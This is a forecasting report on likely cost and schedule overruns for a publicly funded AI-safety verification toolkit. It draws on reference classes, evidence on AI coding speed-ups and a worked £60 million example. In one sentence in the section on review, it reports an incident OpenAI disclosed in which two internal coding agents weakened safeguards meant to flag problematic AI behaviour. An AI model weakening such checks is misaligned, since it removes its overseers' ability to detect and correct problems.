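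Love, Lavagnon Ika and Pinto put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of foresight. They also note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that large projects rely on teams of estimators, who may correct one another. The evidence on this last point is mixed, since Buehler and colleagues found in 2005 that groups predicted their own finishing times more optimistically than individuals did. *Planning for the planning fallacy* supports the critics, as it reports a set of projects that showed little or no planning fallacy in either cost or duration.

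Neither argument for bias is conclusive. Unbiased estimates can still lead to more overruns than underruns if funders favour cheap proposals. Suppose two teams each propose a project that will really cost £10 million, and each is equally likely to estimate £8 million or £12 million. A funder who picks the lower estimate will choose an £8 million proposal, and so see a 25 per cent overrun, three times in four. The average overrun across all cases is about 15 per cent, although neither team is biased. Slow learning doesn't prove bias either, because projects may have become more complicated as planners improved.

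The first argument also does not apply to software. In the 2022 study, the median IT project cost exactly what its planners expected, and only 40 per cent went over budget. By the standard that Budzier and colleagues apply to nuclear plants, typical IT estimates look unbiased. The problem is the extreme overruns, and chain reactions between connected parts are at least as plausible a cause of those as optimism.

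*Bias versus error* (Ika, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) argues for considering bias and error together, which fits the evidence better than blaming either alone. If bias were the only cause, percentage overruns should be similar wherever planners face similar pressures. Schedules offer some support for this, since missile and railway projects slipped by nearly the same percentages, but median cost overruns ranged from zero in IT to 19 per cent in rail and 67 per cent in the nuclear class.

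Whether bias or complexity is the main cause of overruns makes almost no difference to a forecaster with a large, closely matched class, because past overruns include the effects of every cause. It matters when the class is borrowed from another field, as it must be for AI safety. If bias is the main cause, the best class is projects whose planners competed for public money in the same way, whatever they were building. If complexity is the main cause, the best class is projects with similar unknowns and similar connections between their parts, whoever paid for them. A forecaster who can't tell which cause dominates should make a separate forecast with each class.

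Whether an uplift keeps working depends partly on why the estimates were too low. Honest optimists will probably keep making the same errors, but people who lower their estimates on purpose can lower them further once they expect an uplift.

The two sides also disagree about surprises. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that a reference class covers even "unknown unknowns", because the records include whatever went wrong. Love and Pinto reply that statistics can measure known risks but not true uncertainty. Each is right about a different kind of surprise. A class of old projects includes the cost of events that nobody on those projects foresaw, but not the cost of a kind of event that had never happened to any of them. For example, improved AI models could make the tool a programme is building cheap or obsolete halfway through.

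## Adjusting the base rate for AI-assisted engineering and other differences

Nearly all the projects in these reference classes finished before AI models could write much software, whereas a team that starts building a safety toolkit now will have AI agents do much of the coding. An overrun ratio compares the result with the plan, and a team that expects to work faster will promise to finish sooner. AI therefore lowers the ratio only if it helps more than the planners expected, and raises it if it helps less.

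### Three tests for an adjustment

A difference between the new programme and its reference class justifies an adjustment only if it passes three tests:

- **Somebody has measured it.** A team's belief that its tools are better is not a measurement.
- **It affects overruns.** Faster coding does little for a programme that is waiting for a contract.
- **The planners have not already included it in their estimate.**

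The tests are strict because every adjustment reintroduces some of the inside view, and adjustments compound. A forecaster who takes off 20 per cent for good staff, 20 per cent for AI and 20 per cent for a clear goal has cut the ratio almost in half (0.8³ = 0.51) without any data to support it.

The third test is the easiest to fail. Write *r* for the overrun ratio from the class, *a* for the time the work will really take with AI as a share of the time without it, and *e* for the share that the planners assumed. The ratio to apply to their plan is

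$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r \times \frac{a}{e}$$

Suppose that a programme would take 48 months on a plan without AI, and that AI really cuts the time by a quarter. The P80 schedule ratio for rail, 1.61, then gives these forecasts:

| What the planners assumed | Their plan | Ratio to apply | P80 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 48 months | 1.21 | 58 months |
| The real saving, a quarter | 36 months | 1.61 | 58 months |
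| A saving of half | 24 months | 2.42 | 58 months |

The forecast is the same each time, because the planners' beliefs don't change how long the work takes. Applying the lower ratio of 1.21 to the 36-month plan gives 43 months, which is wrong because it counts the same saving twice.

Funders can guard against this by asking applicants how much AI help they assumed in their schedules. Applicants writing in 2026 almost certainly assumed some, so any unforeseen speed-up will have to come mostly from models released later.

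### How quickly AI is getting better at software

Those later models may be much better. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks and 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon has reached about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months.

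At that rate, the horizon would double ten times during a three-year programme, a thousandfold increase. No planner can sensibly build that into a schedule, so some of the effect will probably be unforeseen. But the horizon measures which tasks a model can do, not how much sooner a project finishes.

The level of the time horizon trend is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put a 40-hour horizon between 17 and 92 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes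 to five hours.

The most impressive single results come from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test developed with METR in which a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251, and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the model was roughly six to 50 times faster. The same model had the highest score at launch, 56 per cent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed the most complex tasks.

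MirrorCode's tasks are easier than building a safety toolkit, which has no original program to copy. As Epoch AI points out, the original program, its documentation and its example inputs together amount to a precise specification. The model can also run the original as often as needed to check the correct output. Some models' training data may also have included the original code, although they succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of this.

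AI does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In METR's update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing such tests is part of the work that safety programmes pay for.

OpenAI reported a similar unevenness in its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

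| Type of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% (23% in March) |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% (13% in March) |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users, August to October | 25% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March does not measure the agents' ability alone, but it is still large for seven months.

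An agent's success rate implies a rough speed-up. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, setting up and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person starts from scratch if the attempt fails. The work is then about 1.5 times as fast at a 46 per cent success rate, three times as fast at 79 per cent, and only 1.2 times as fast at 25 per cent. These figures are pessimistic, since a failed attempt often leaves something worth keeping, but the speed-up still depends heavily on the kind of work. Most of a verification toolkit is new infrastructure code, which is probably closer to the 25 per cent task than to the 79 per cent one.

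### How much faster engineers really work

Controlled trials give much smaller gains than these tests. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned the tasks of 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
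| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most dropped out. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI.

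TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this explanation, though the effect is modest. The average speed-up was 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25 per cent.

People report far more than this when asked. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the *value* of their work at only 1.4 to two times, depending on how METR worded the question. The gap makes sense because people use AI for things that were not worth the effort without it, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read from a table.

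Even the value figures may be too high. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

Records of actual work have a similar problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 sessions by seven of its technical staff. It estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used an agent, and treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that some of the code would have taken too long to write by hand, so without an agent nobody would have worked the hours counted as saved.

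The gap between the gains people believe AI brings and the gains trials find is a risk for forecasts. Planners who believe the survey will divide their schedules by two or three, and if the real gain is smaller, their overruns will be worse than they would have been without AI.

### The bottleneck calculation

Even a large gain in coding speed shortens only the part of the schedule that consists of coding. If coding takes up a share *p* of the schedule and becomes *s* times faster, the new duration as a share of the old one is

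$$a = (1 - p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

If coding takes up 40 per cent of the schedule and becomes five times faster, the programme takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, or 68 per cent, of its original time. Even if coding took no time at all, the programme would still take 60 per cent of its original time.

| Coding's share of the schedule | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 80% | 75% |
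| 40% | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 52% | 40% |

Once coding is a few times faster, the share of the work that is coding matters more than the exact speedup, and that share is poorly known. Dubach (2026), a personal blog, estimates that writing code takes up 25 to 35 per cent of the software lifecycle, but gives little support for the figure.

In formal verification, AI may save more effort on the proofs than on the code. The proof took 11 of seL4's roughly 22 person-years, so cutting that effort to a fifth would reduce the total to about 13 person-years, or 60 per cent of the original. Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries suggest that savings of this kind are realistic. But to calculate an uplift, we would also need to know how much effort each proof took and how much was expected.

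The second test, that the difference must affect overruns, now makes a big difference to the result. Take the 48-month plan again, with no AI assumed, and a P80 outcome of 77 months. The programme has 29 months of delay, and the effect of faster coding depends on where that delay occurs:

| Where the delay occurs | Duration with coding five times faster | Ratio to the 48-month plan |
|---|---|---|
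| All in coding | 38 months | 0.80 |
| In proportion to the plan | 52 months | 1.09 |
| All outside coding | 62 months | 1.29 |

The last row probably fits a public programme best. Auditors mostly blamed the delays they examined on unclear requirements, late contracts and poor integration, and seldom on slow programmers. A forecaster who expects coding to become five times faster, and is sure that the planners do not expect this, should therefore multiply the P80 ratio by about 0.8 (1.29 ÷ 1.61) rather than 0.68.

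### Whether the bottleneck is real

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives the best argument that calculations like this are too pessimistic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of their time and the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, their code output could at most have doubled, because they would have had no use for more code than that. So they must be using additional code to replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

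Kwa's simplest model allows for this. Research output is code raised to the power *β* times everything else raised to the power 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of time that coding used to take. If code output grows by a factor *M* and nothing else improves, total output grows by

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

which is √8, or about 2.8, when *β* is one half. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5. Applied to the earlier example, with a share of 0.4 and five times as much code, the formula gives 1.9, so the programme would take 53 per cent of its original time instead of 68.

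The measure of code is the weak point, because AI tends to write more lines for the same result. If a line is worth a little over half what it used to be, Kwa's own estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. In April 2026 Anthropic put AI's effect on its overall progress well below a doubling, but this is a different quantity because overall progress also depends on computing power. According to Newsroom America, a METR study in November suggested that AI might now be doubling the pace at Anthropic.

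Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and its performance on open-ended work.

Both sides could be right about different organisations. An AI company can turn more code into more research by changing its goals to suit whatever work has become easier. A programme with a fixed list of deliverables has less freedom to do this, because extra code cannot replace a missing specification. AI companies also use the tools more. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used its coding agent, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. For a publicly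 funded toolkit, the strict formula is the safer choice.

### What is likely to stay slow

The specification will probably be the hardest part to speed up. A proof checker can confirm that software meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants tools that help people audit them. Some of the choices are political, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should have a say. AI can draft the options, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to consult the people affected.

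Agents can produce code faster than people can review it, and skipping review is a bad idea, especially for a safety tool. EconoTimes reports that, in an incident OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards that were supposed to flag problematic AI behaviour. Machine-checked proofs reduce how much code people need to read, but only for the properties that somebody thought to specify.

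Hiring and procurement barely depend on coding speed. ARIA opened its cybersecurity call in May 2026 with an earliest start date in September, so about a fifth of the programme's remaining schedule had to pass before any team could begin. Integration may get easier when agents can rewrite an interface overnight, unless the teams disagree about what the interface should do. Adoption takes the longest. HACMS had working tools by 2017, but verification is still not routine in industry.

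### Requirements that change with each model

Faster AI can also increase the amount of work. ARIA originally designed its toolkit for human experts, but by May 2026 Ammann was planning for AI agents to be the heaviest users. Such a toolkit has to store proofs as structured data instead of text files, and let many agents search for proofs in parallel. People will still use it, mainly to steer and audit the agents. The change is sensible, but it alters the toolkit's foundations two years into a three-and-a-half-year programme.

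How much time this adds depends on how much finished work has to be redone after each change. Suppose that a new generation of models arrives every six months during a 48-month programme, with seven arrivals before the end, and that each one forces the team to redo 10 per cent of what it has finished. If the work proceeds evenly, the rework adds up to 35 per cent of the original programme. A schedule that had been reduced to 68 per cent of the original would then rise to 92 per cent, and most of the gain from AI would be lost. At 5 per cent per arrival, it would rise to 80 per cent. Both rates are invented, and ARIA has published nothing that could replace them.

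AI can also raise a programme's cost while shortening its schedule. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Over 220 working days, that would be about $530,000 a year per person, or more than $10 million for a team of 20. Few public programmes will spend close to this much, but one that fixed its computing budget in 2024 may have to choose between overspending and working more slowly than everyone else.

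### Tools that are overtaken before they are finished

A programme can deliver everything it promised and still produce something nobody needs any more. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning work partly to avoid this, and the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test lost much of its value in its first round.

METR has had the same trouble with its own tools. Its second developer trial began in August 2025, but by February 2026 METR was redesigning the study because too many developers refused to work without AI. In April 2026, Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete too. METR kept the chart usable by adding much longer tasks, so a funder can extend a tool's life by paying for updates.

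Like famous IT failures, these cases can't supply a base rate. A simple model does show what a forecaster would need to find out. If half of all tools of a given kind are overtaken within *h* months of approval, at a constant rate, the chance that one delivered after *t* months is still useful is

$$P(\text{still useful at } t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

| Half are overtaken within | Delivered on time, at 48 months | Delivered at P80, after 77 months |
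|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 25% | 11% |
| 60 months | 57% | 41% |
| 120 months | 76% | 64% |

A 29-month delay reduces a tool's value in every row, but the kind of tool matters more. Tests of what AI can do belong near the top of the table, since each new model may pass them. A small proof checker belongs near the bottom or below it, because it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and better models produce more proofs for it to check. A funder worried about obsolescence should therefore commission the checker as a long project and the tests as a series of short ones.

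This risk should stay out of the overrun ratio, which doesn't measure usefulness. The forecaster needs to estimate the chance of delivery first, then separately estimate the chance that the work will still be useful.

### The size of each adjustment

Some differences unrelated to AI come closer to passing the tests. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that cost overrun increases with each year of project length, which would add about 4.5 percentage points for a 48-month programme compared with their 35-month average. A safety toolkit should benefit from having no old data to migrate and from starting with a small working version, but nobody has measured by how much.

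The best central forecast therefore leaves the ratio from the class alone. A forecaster who expects AI to surprise the planners can publish a second forecast with the schedule ratio multiplied by 0.8, provided that the planners have said what they assumed. The schedule figures in this table take coding to be 40 per cent of the work:

| Difference from the class | Effect on overrun | Evidence | Size |
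|---|---|---|---|
| AI speed-up already in the plan | None | Follows from the definition of the ratio | × 1.0 |
| Unforeseen speed-up, late-2025 tools | Down | METR's second trial; probably too low, and both intervals include zero | Schedule × 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Unforeseen fivefold speed-up in coding | Down | Calculation; no trial has measured a gain this large | Schedule × 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Planners expect 20% less coding time and get 19% more | Up | METR's first trial, with early-2025 tools | Schedule × 1.17; out of date |
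| Longer programme | Up | Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public IT projects | 4.2 points of cost per extra year; unstable |
| Cheaper proofs | Down | Anthropic's 123 libraries | **No defensible number** |
| Requirements that change with each model | Up | ARIA's redesigned toolkit | **No defensible number** |
| Spending on AI | Up, for cost only | OpenAI's internal use | **No defensible number** |
| No old data to migrate | Down | Causes listed by auditors | **No defensible number** |
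| Small working version at the start | Down | Seven research programmes | **No defensible number** |
| Tool overtaken by better AI | None, but it lowers the tool's value | ARIA, the AI Security Institute and METR | **No defensible number** |

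## A worked forecast for a £60 million, 42-month programme

In this invented example, a government approves £60 million and 42 months for an open-source verification toolkit and one demonstration of it in real use. Every forecast below is an original calculation from published records. On fairly reasonable assumptions, the programme has about a 40 per cent chance of delivering everything it promised for £60 million, and about a 14 per cent chance of doing so by month 42. The 40 per cent figure depends heavily on the type of project used for comparison. It would be 52 per cent if the programme behaves like an ordinary IT project and 3 per cent if it behaves like a nuclear one.

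The £60 million is the estimate at approval, in constant prices. It includes the applicants' own contingency, as the estimates in the IT class often did.

### What the full promise would cost

Imagine first that the funder will pay whatever the work costs. The median finished IT project cost what its planners expected, so the P50 is £60 million. For P80, the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to all projects above a ratio of 1.0 has a density exponent of 3.2. Since 40 per cent of projects exceeded 1.0, the chance of exceeding a ratio *x* is

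$$P(X > x) = 0.40\,x^{-2.2}$$

Setting this to 0.20 gives a ratio of 1.37, or £82 million. For P90 and above, the curve that starts at 2.0 matches the data better. With 10.6 per cent of projects above 2.0 and a tail exponent of 1.3, the ratio at level *p* is

$$x_p = 2\left(\frac{0.106}{1-p}\right)^{1/1.3}$$

The choice of curve makes a large difference at the highest percentiles. Using the curve that starts at 1.0 for every percentile would put P99 at about £320 million instead of £740 million.

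The pessimistic comparison is the reference class that Budzier and colleagues built for nuclear waste stores. Most of the projects in it are power plants. The class was meant for public projects with few precedents and strict safety requirements, and the demonstration fits that description, although a proof checker has almost nothing in common with a reactor.

| Level | IT ratio | IT forecast | Nuclear ratio | Nuclear forecast |
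|---|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1.0 | £60 million | 1.67 | £100 million |
| P80 | 1.4 | £82 million | 3.02 | £181 million |
| P90 | 2.1 | £125 million | 3.81 | £229 million |
| P95 | 3.6 | £214 million | 5.27 | £316 million |
| P99 | 12 | £740 million | Not published | Not published |

At P50 the two classes differ by £40 million, which is two-thirds of the whole budget. By P80 the difference is about £100 million.

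### How long it would take

The public IT projects that Budzier and Flyvbjerg call normal, which stayed near their budgets, had a median delay of 24 per cent. The same delay would extend this programme from 42 months to 52. The 28 per cent of projects that went over budget had a median cost overrun of 47 per cent and a median delay of 38 per cent, which would mean £88 million and 58 months here. The nuclear class gives 59 months at P50 and 86 at P80.

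A typical IT project, then, finishes on budget but ten months late. At the planned rate of spending, about £1.4 million a month, ten more months would cost £14 million, so a project that finishes late but on budget must have spent more slowly than planned. If the funder closes such a programme at month 42 and progress has been steady, the team will have finished about 81 per cent of the work and have more than £11 million left. An underspend halfway through may therefore be a sign of delay rather than savings.

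### The chance of delivery on a fixed budget

Now suppose that the funder will not pay more than £60 million, so that any overrun becomes a scope shortfall. The chance of full delivery is the chance that the programme survives, multiplied by the chance that a surviving programme meets its estimate:

$$0.86 \times 0.60 \approx 0.52$$

The 0.86 comes from the 14 per cent cancellation rate in El Emam and Koru's surveys. Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where Jørgensen works, estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of IT projects never finish or bring their clients little or no benefit. Using that range instead would give a 48 to 54 per cent chance of full delivery. Only 28 per cent of projects in the older public-sector sample went over budget, but half the projects in the sample had lost funding, so staying within budget is weak evidence of what they delivered.

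In the nuclear class, about 4 per cent of projects met their estimates. With the same cancellation rate, the chance of full delivery is about 3 per cent.

Partial delivery is more likely, and what gets left out depends on the order of the work. Suppose the plan allots £48 million to the toolkit and the other £12 million to the demonstration, which comes last. The team can finish the toolkit within £60 million if the cost ratio is no higher than 60 ÷ 48, or 1.25. About 74 per cent of finished IT projects and 29 per cent of finished nuclear projects stayed within that ratio. Allowing for cancellation, the chance of finishing the toolkit is 64 per cent based on the IT class and 25 per cent based on the nuclear class.

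These figures assume that the work is possible. IT projects rarely depend on an unsolved research problem, so if nobody can write a usable specification for the demonstration, the true chance of delivering it is lower than any calculated here. The research record is too small to estimate that risk.

### Meeting the cost and the date together

A programme's chance of meeting both its budget and its deadline can't be higher than its chance of meeting the harder of the two. Good data on how many IT projects finish on time are scarce. About one in four of the 116 defence programmes finished on time, so this forecast uses 25 per cent as the chance of finishing by month 42.

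It is tempting to multiply 60 per cent by 25 per cent and get 15 per cent. That would be right only if cost and schedule were unrelated, and they aren't. The projects with the worst cost overruns in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2011 article were also very late. Projects that meet their budgets are therefore more likely than others to meet their dates, and the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{cost met}) \times P(\text{date met} \mid \text{cost met})$$

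The last term is the probability that a project meets its date, given that it met its cost. It is higher than 25 per cent, but nobody seems to have published it for public IT. The chance of meeting both must be between 15 per cent, if the two are independent, and 25 per cent, if every project that finishes on time is also on budget. A correlation of 0.5 in a standard bivariate normal model gives 21 per cent. Allowing for the chance of cancellation reduces this to 18 per cent.

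(Multiplying by 0.86 for cancellation is legitimate because the other figures are shares of *finished* projects, so they are already conditional on survival.)

The 18 per cent figure may be too high. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives figures from Budzier's database of projects in every sector. Half of them were on budget or better, 8 per cent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent also delivered their promised benefits. So about 16 per cent of the on-budget projects finished on time, and if the rest were no more punctual, the share for all projects was no higher than that. The database includes dams and Olympic Games as well as software, so it is a check on the forecast rather than a replacement for it.

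NASA (2012) calls the chance of meeting both the cost and schedule targets the joint confidence level. According to GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration’s Schedule Management Handbook*, NASA normally plans and budgets its projects at a joint level of 70 per cent. If cost and schedule were independent, each would need a confidence level of about 84 per cent to reach that level. A plan with a P80 budget and a P80 date would then have a joint level of 64 per cent, but the level could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent depending on how the two risks are related.

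### How much the choice of class matters

The forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each class, and should then combine the classes by mixing their distributions. A 25 per cent weight on the nuclear class then means a 25 per cent chance that the programme behaves like a project from that class. Averaging the percentiles instead gives the wrong answer. With equal weights, the average of the two P80 figures is about £134 million, but the P80 of the mixed distribution is £151 million.

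| Weight on nuclear class | P50 cost | P80 cost | Toolkit finished for £60 million | Everything finished for £60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £60 million | £86 million | 64% | 52% |
| **25%** | **£63 million** | **£111 million** | **54%** | **40%** |
| 50% | £74 million | £151 million | 44% | 28% |
| 75% | £85 million | £171 million | 35% | 15% |
| 100% | £100 million | £181 million | 25% | 3% |

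(The top row has a P80 of £86 million instead of £82 million because a mixture needs one continuous curve between the measured shares at 1.0 and 2.0, and the published curve falls slightly below the second of them.)

A weight of 25 per cent on the nuclear projects seems about right for this programme. Most of the money pays for software, and the parts of the toolkit have precedents. But the demonstration, which takes a fifth of the budget, has hardly any, and its problems could spread back into the toolkit. The weight is a judgement, and a choice of 50 per cent would be hard to refute. With a weight of 25 per cent, the chance of full delivery for £60 million by month 42 falls from 18 to about 14 per cent, because almost no nuclear project met both its cost and schedule targets.

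### The tail exponent

With a tail exponent of 2.1, the IT class gives a P95 of £171 million and a P99 of about £370 million. With an exponent of 0.92, the P95 rises to £271 million and the P99 to almost £1.6 billion. The difference matters mainly to a funder who pays whatever the work costs. The chance of full delivery for £60 million and the P80 stay the same, because both depend on the part of the curve below the tail.

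### One adjustment for AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent record of AI's effect on a whole engineering organisation. It covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into the product) per person within a year.

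The company got there in the tenth month. But output hardly changed when the order went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they gained experience. After controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start and how much to use the tools. Gains were largest in newer code, which is encouraging for a toolkit built from scratch.

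Pull requests aren't finished products, but suppose that coding really does become 1.5 times as fast, that it takes up 40 per cent of a schedule planned without AI, and that all the delay occurs elsewhere. The effect depends on what the planners had assumed:

| Speed-up the planners assumed | Change | Public IT, typical | Nuclear P50 | Nuclear P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 months earlier | 46 months | 53 months | 80 months |
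| 1.5 times | None | 52 months | 59 months | 86 months |
| Twice | 3.5 months later | 56 months | 62 months | 89 months |

None of these typical forecasts meets the 42-month deadline. An unforeseen fivefold speed-up would cut the public IT forecast by about 13 months, to 39 months, but no controlled study has found a gain that large. The Project Management Institute reports that generative AI makes individuals about 40 per cent more productive but companies only about 5 per cent more. A 5 per cent gain across the whole programme would save two months.

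Review could also use up much of the saving. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers reversed changes stayed flat, so quality may not have suffered. But if the toolkit's builders kept careful human review, and it grew from 10 to 20 per cent of the original schedule, the saving would shrink from 5.6 months to 1.4.

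### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the central forecast and changes one input at a time. The AI row assumes that the planners expected no speed-up, that cost and schedule fall by the same percentage of their planned values, and that the AI itself costs nothing, so its estimate of the savings is generous.

| Input | Central value | Alternative | Full delivery for £60 million | P80 cost |
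|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | | | 40% | £111 million |
| Weight on nuclear class | 25% | 0% | 52% | £86 million |
| Weight on nuclear class | 25% | 100% | 3% | £181 million |
| Cancellation rate | 14% | 9% | 42% | £111 million |
| Cancellation rate | 14% | 24% | 35% | £111 million |
| Tail exponent | 1.3 | 2.1 or 0.92 | 40% | £111 million |
| Faster coding with AI | Already in the plan | 1.5 times, unforeseen | 48% | £104 million |

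The weight on the nuclear class matters by far the most. Raising it from 25 to 50 per cent lowers the chance of full delivery by 12 points, which is more than the effect of the entire AI adjustment or of moving from the lowest to the highest cancellation rate. A forecaster with a week to improve this forecast would do better to find out which finished projects the programme resembles than to refine the exponent.

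### Updating the forecast at a milestone

A halfway milestone is useful mainly because it helps to show which reference class fits the programme. It should test the riskiest part of the plan on a small scale. For this programme, a good milestone would be to specify one safety property of the demonstration system, prove it and check the proof with the actual toolkit by month 21, for no more than £30 million. "Half the code is written" would be a poor milestone, because it could be true even if the parts don't work together.

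Suppose that first halves meet their cost estimates as often as whole projects do, which means 60 per cent of the time in the IT class and 4 per cent in the nuclear class. If the team reaches the milestone for £30 million or less, Bayes' rule changes the weight on the nuclear class from 25 per cent to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.04}{0.25 \times 0.04 + 0.75 \times 0.60} \approx 0.02$$

If it spends more than that, the same rule raises the weight to 44 per cent.

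The risk of cancellation also falls, from 14 per cent to about 7 per cent, once a programme has completed its design, because more than half of the abandoned projects in McManus and Wood-Harper's survey ended during design.

If the programme reaches the milestone on budget, the chance of full delivery rises from 40 to about 55 per cent. This estimate assumes that performance in the second half is independent of performance in the first. The true figure is probably higher, because projects that start well probably tend to continue well.

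If the milestone costs £40 million, £20 million remains for work planned at £30 million, so full delivery requires the second half to cost a third less than its estimate. In *Double Whammy*, only 6 per cent of projects finished more than 30 per cent under budget, and none in the nuclear class did. The chance of full delivery drops to about 3 per cent.

The forecast for partial delivery then becomes more useful. If the second half overruns as badly as the first, the remaining £20 million buys £15 million of planned work, and the programme ends with £45 million of the original £60 million plan complete, which is not quite enough to finish the toolkit. If the second half goes exactly to plan, the team finishes the toolkit and about a sixth of the demonstration. In either case, the early overrun of £10 million means the programme can no longer afford to complete the demonstration, 21 months before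 its accounts would show anything wrong.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on whether IT overruns tend to appear early or late, so it is uncertain how far to trust a single milestone. If overruns mostly appear late, a good result at month 21 is weak evidence and should raise the estimated chance of full delivery by less than 15 points. Budzier and colleagues report that updated forecasts for construction projects are typically reliable once 70 to 80 per cent of the work is complete, because planners know most of the risks by then. For a programme that keeps to its schedule, that would be between months 29 and 34. Software projects that leave integration and deployment until the end may become predictable later.

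## Using the forecast in funding decisions

Governments have rules for turning a forecast into a budget. For the hypothetical £60 million, 42-month toolkit, British guidance starts from a cost of £180 million. NASA's rule would require a budget of at least £87 million, and the American law on weapons programmes would require a formal review if the cost reached £90 million. These figures serve different purposes, and none of them shows whether the toolkit is worth building.

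### Official rules in Britain and the United States

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's current guide to appraising spending proposals, requires officials to raise their estimates of cost and time at the start of an appraisal to allow for optimism bias. They should base the increase on their own organisation's average past error. If they have no such record, they can use the standard percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* (2013), which draws on a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) still refers officials to the 2013 guidance.

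Software belongs to the category "equipment and development", which also covers "leading edge projects". Its range is 10 to 200 per cent on capital cost and 10 to 54 per cent on duration, so the toolkit would cost £66 million to £180 million and take 46 to 65 months. The top of the range is the average overrun of past projects, measured from the outline business case, rather than a worst case. Officials have to start there and can move down only as far as they have dealt with the causes of overruns, which somebody independent should verify. The bottom of the range is a target for well-managed projects by the time they sign contracts, so a research proposal that uses it at approval needs strong evidence.

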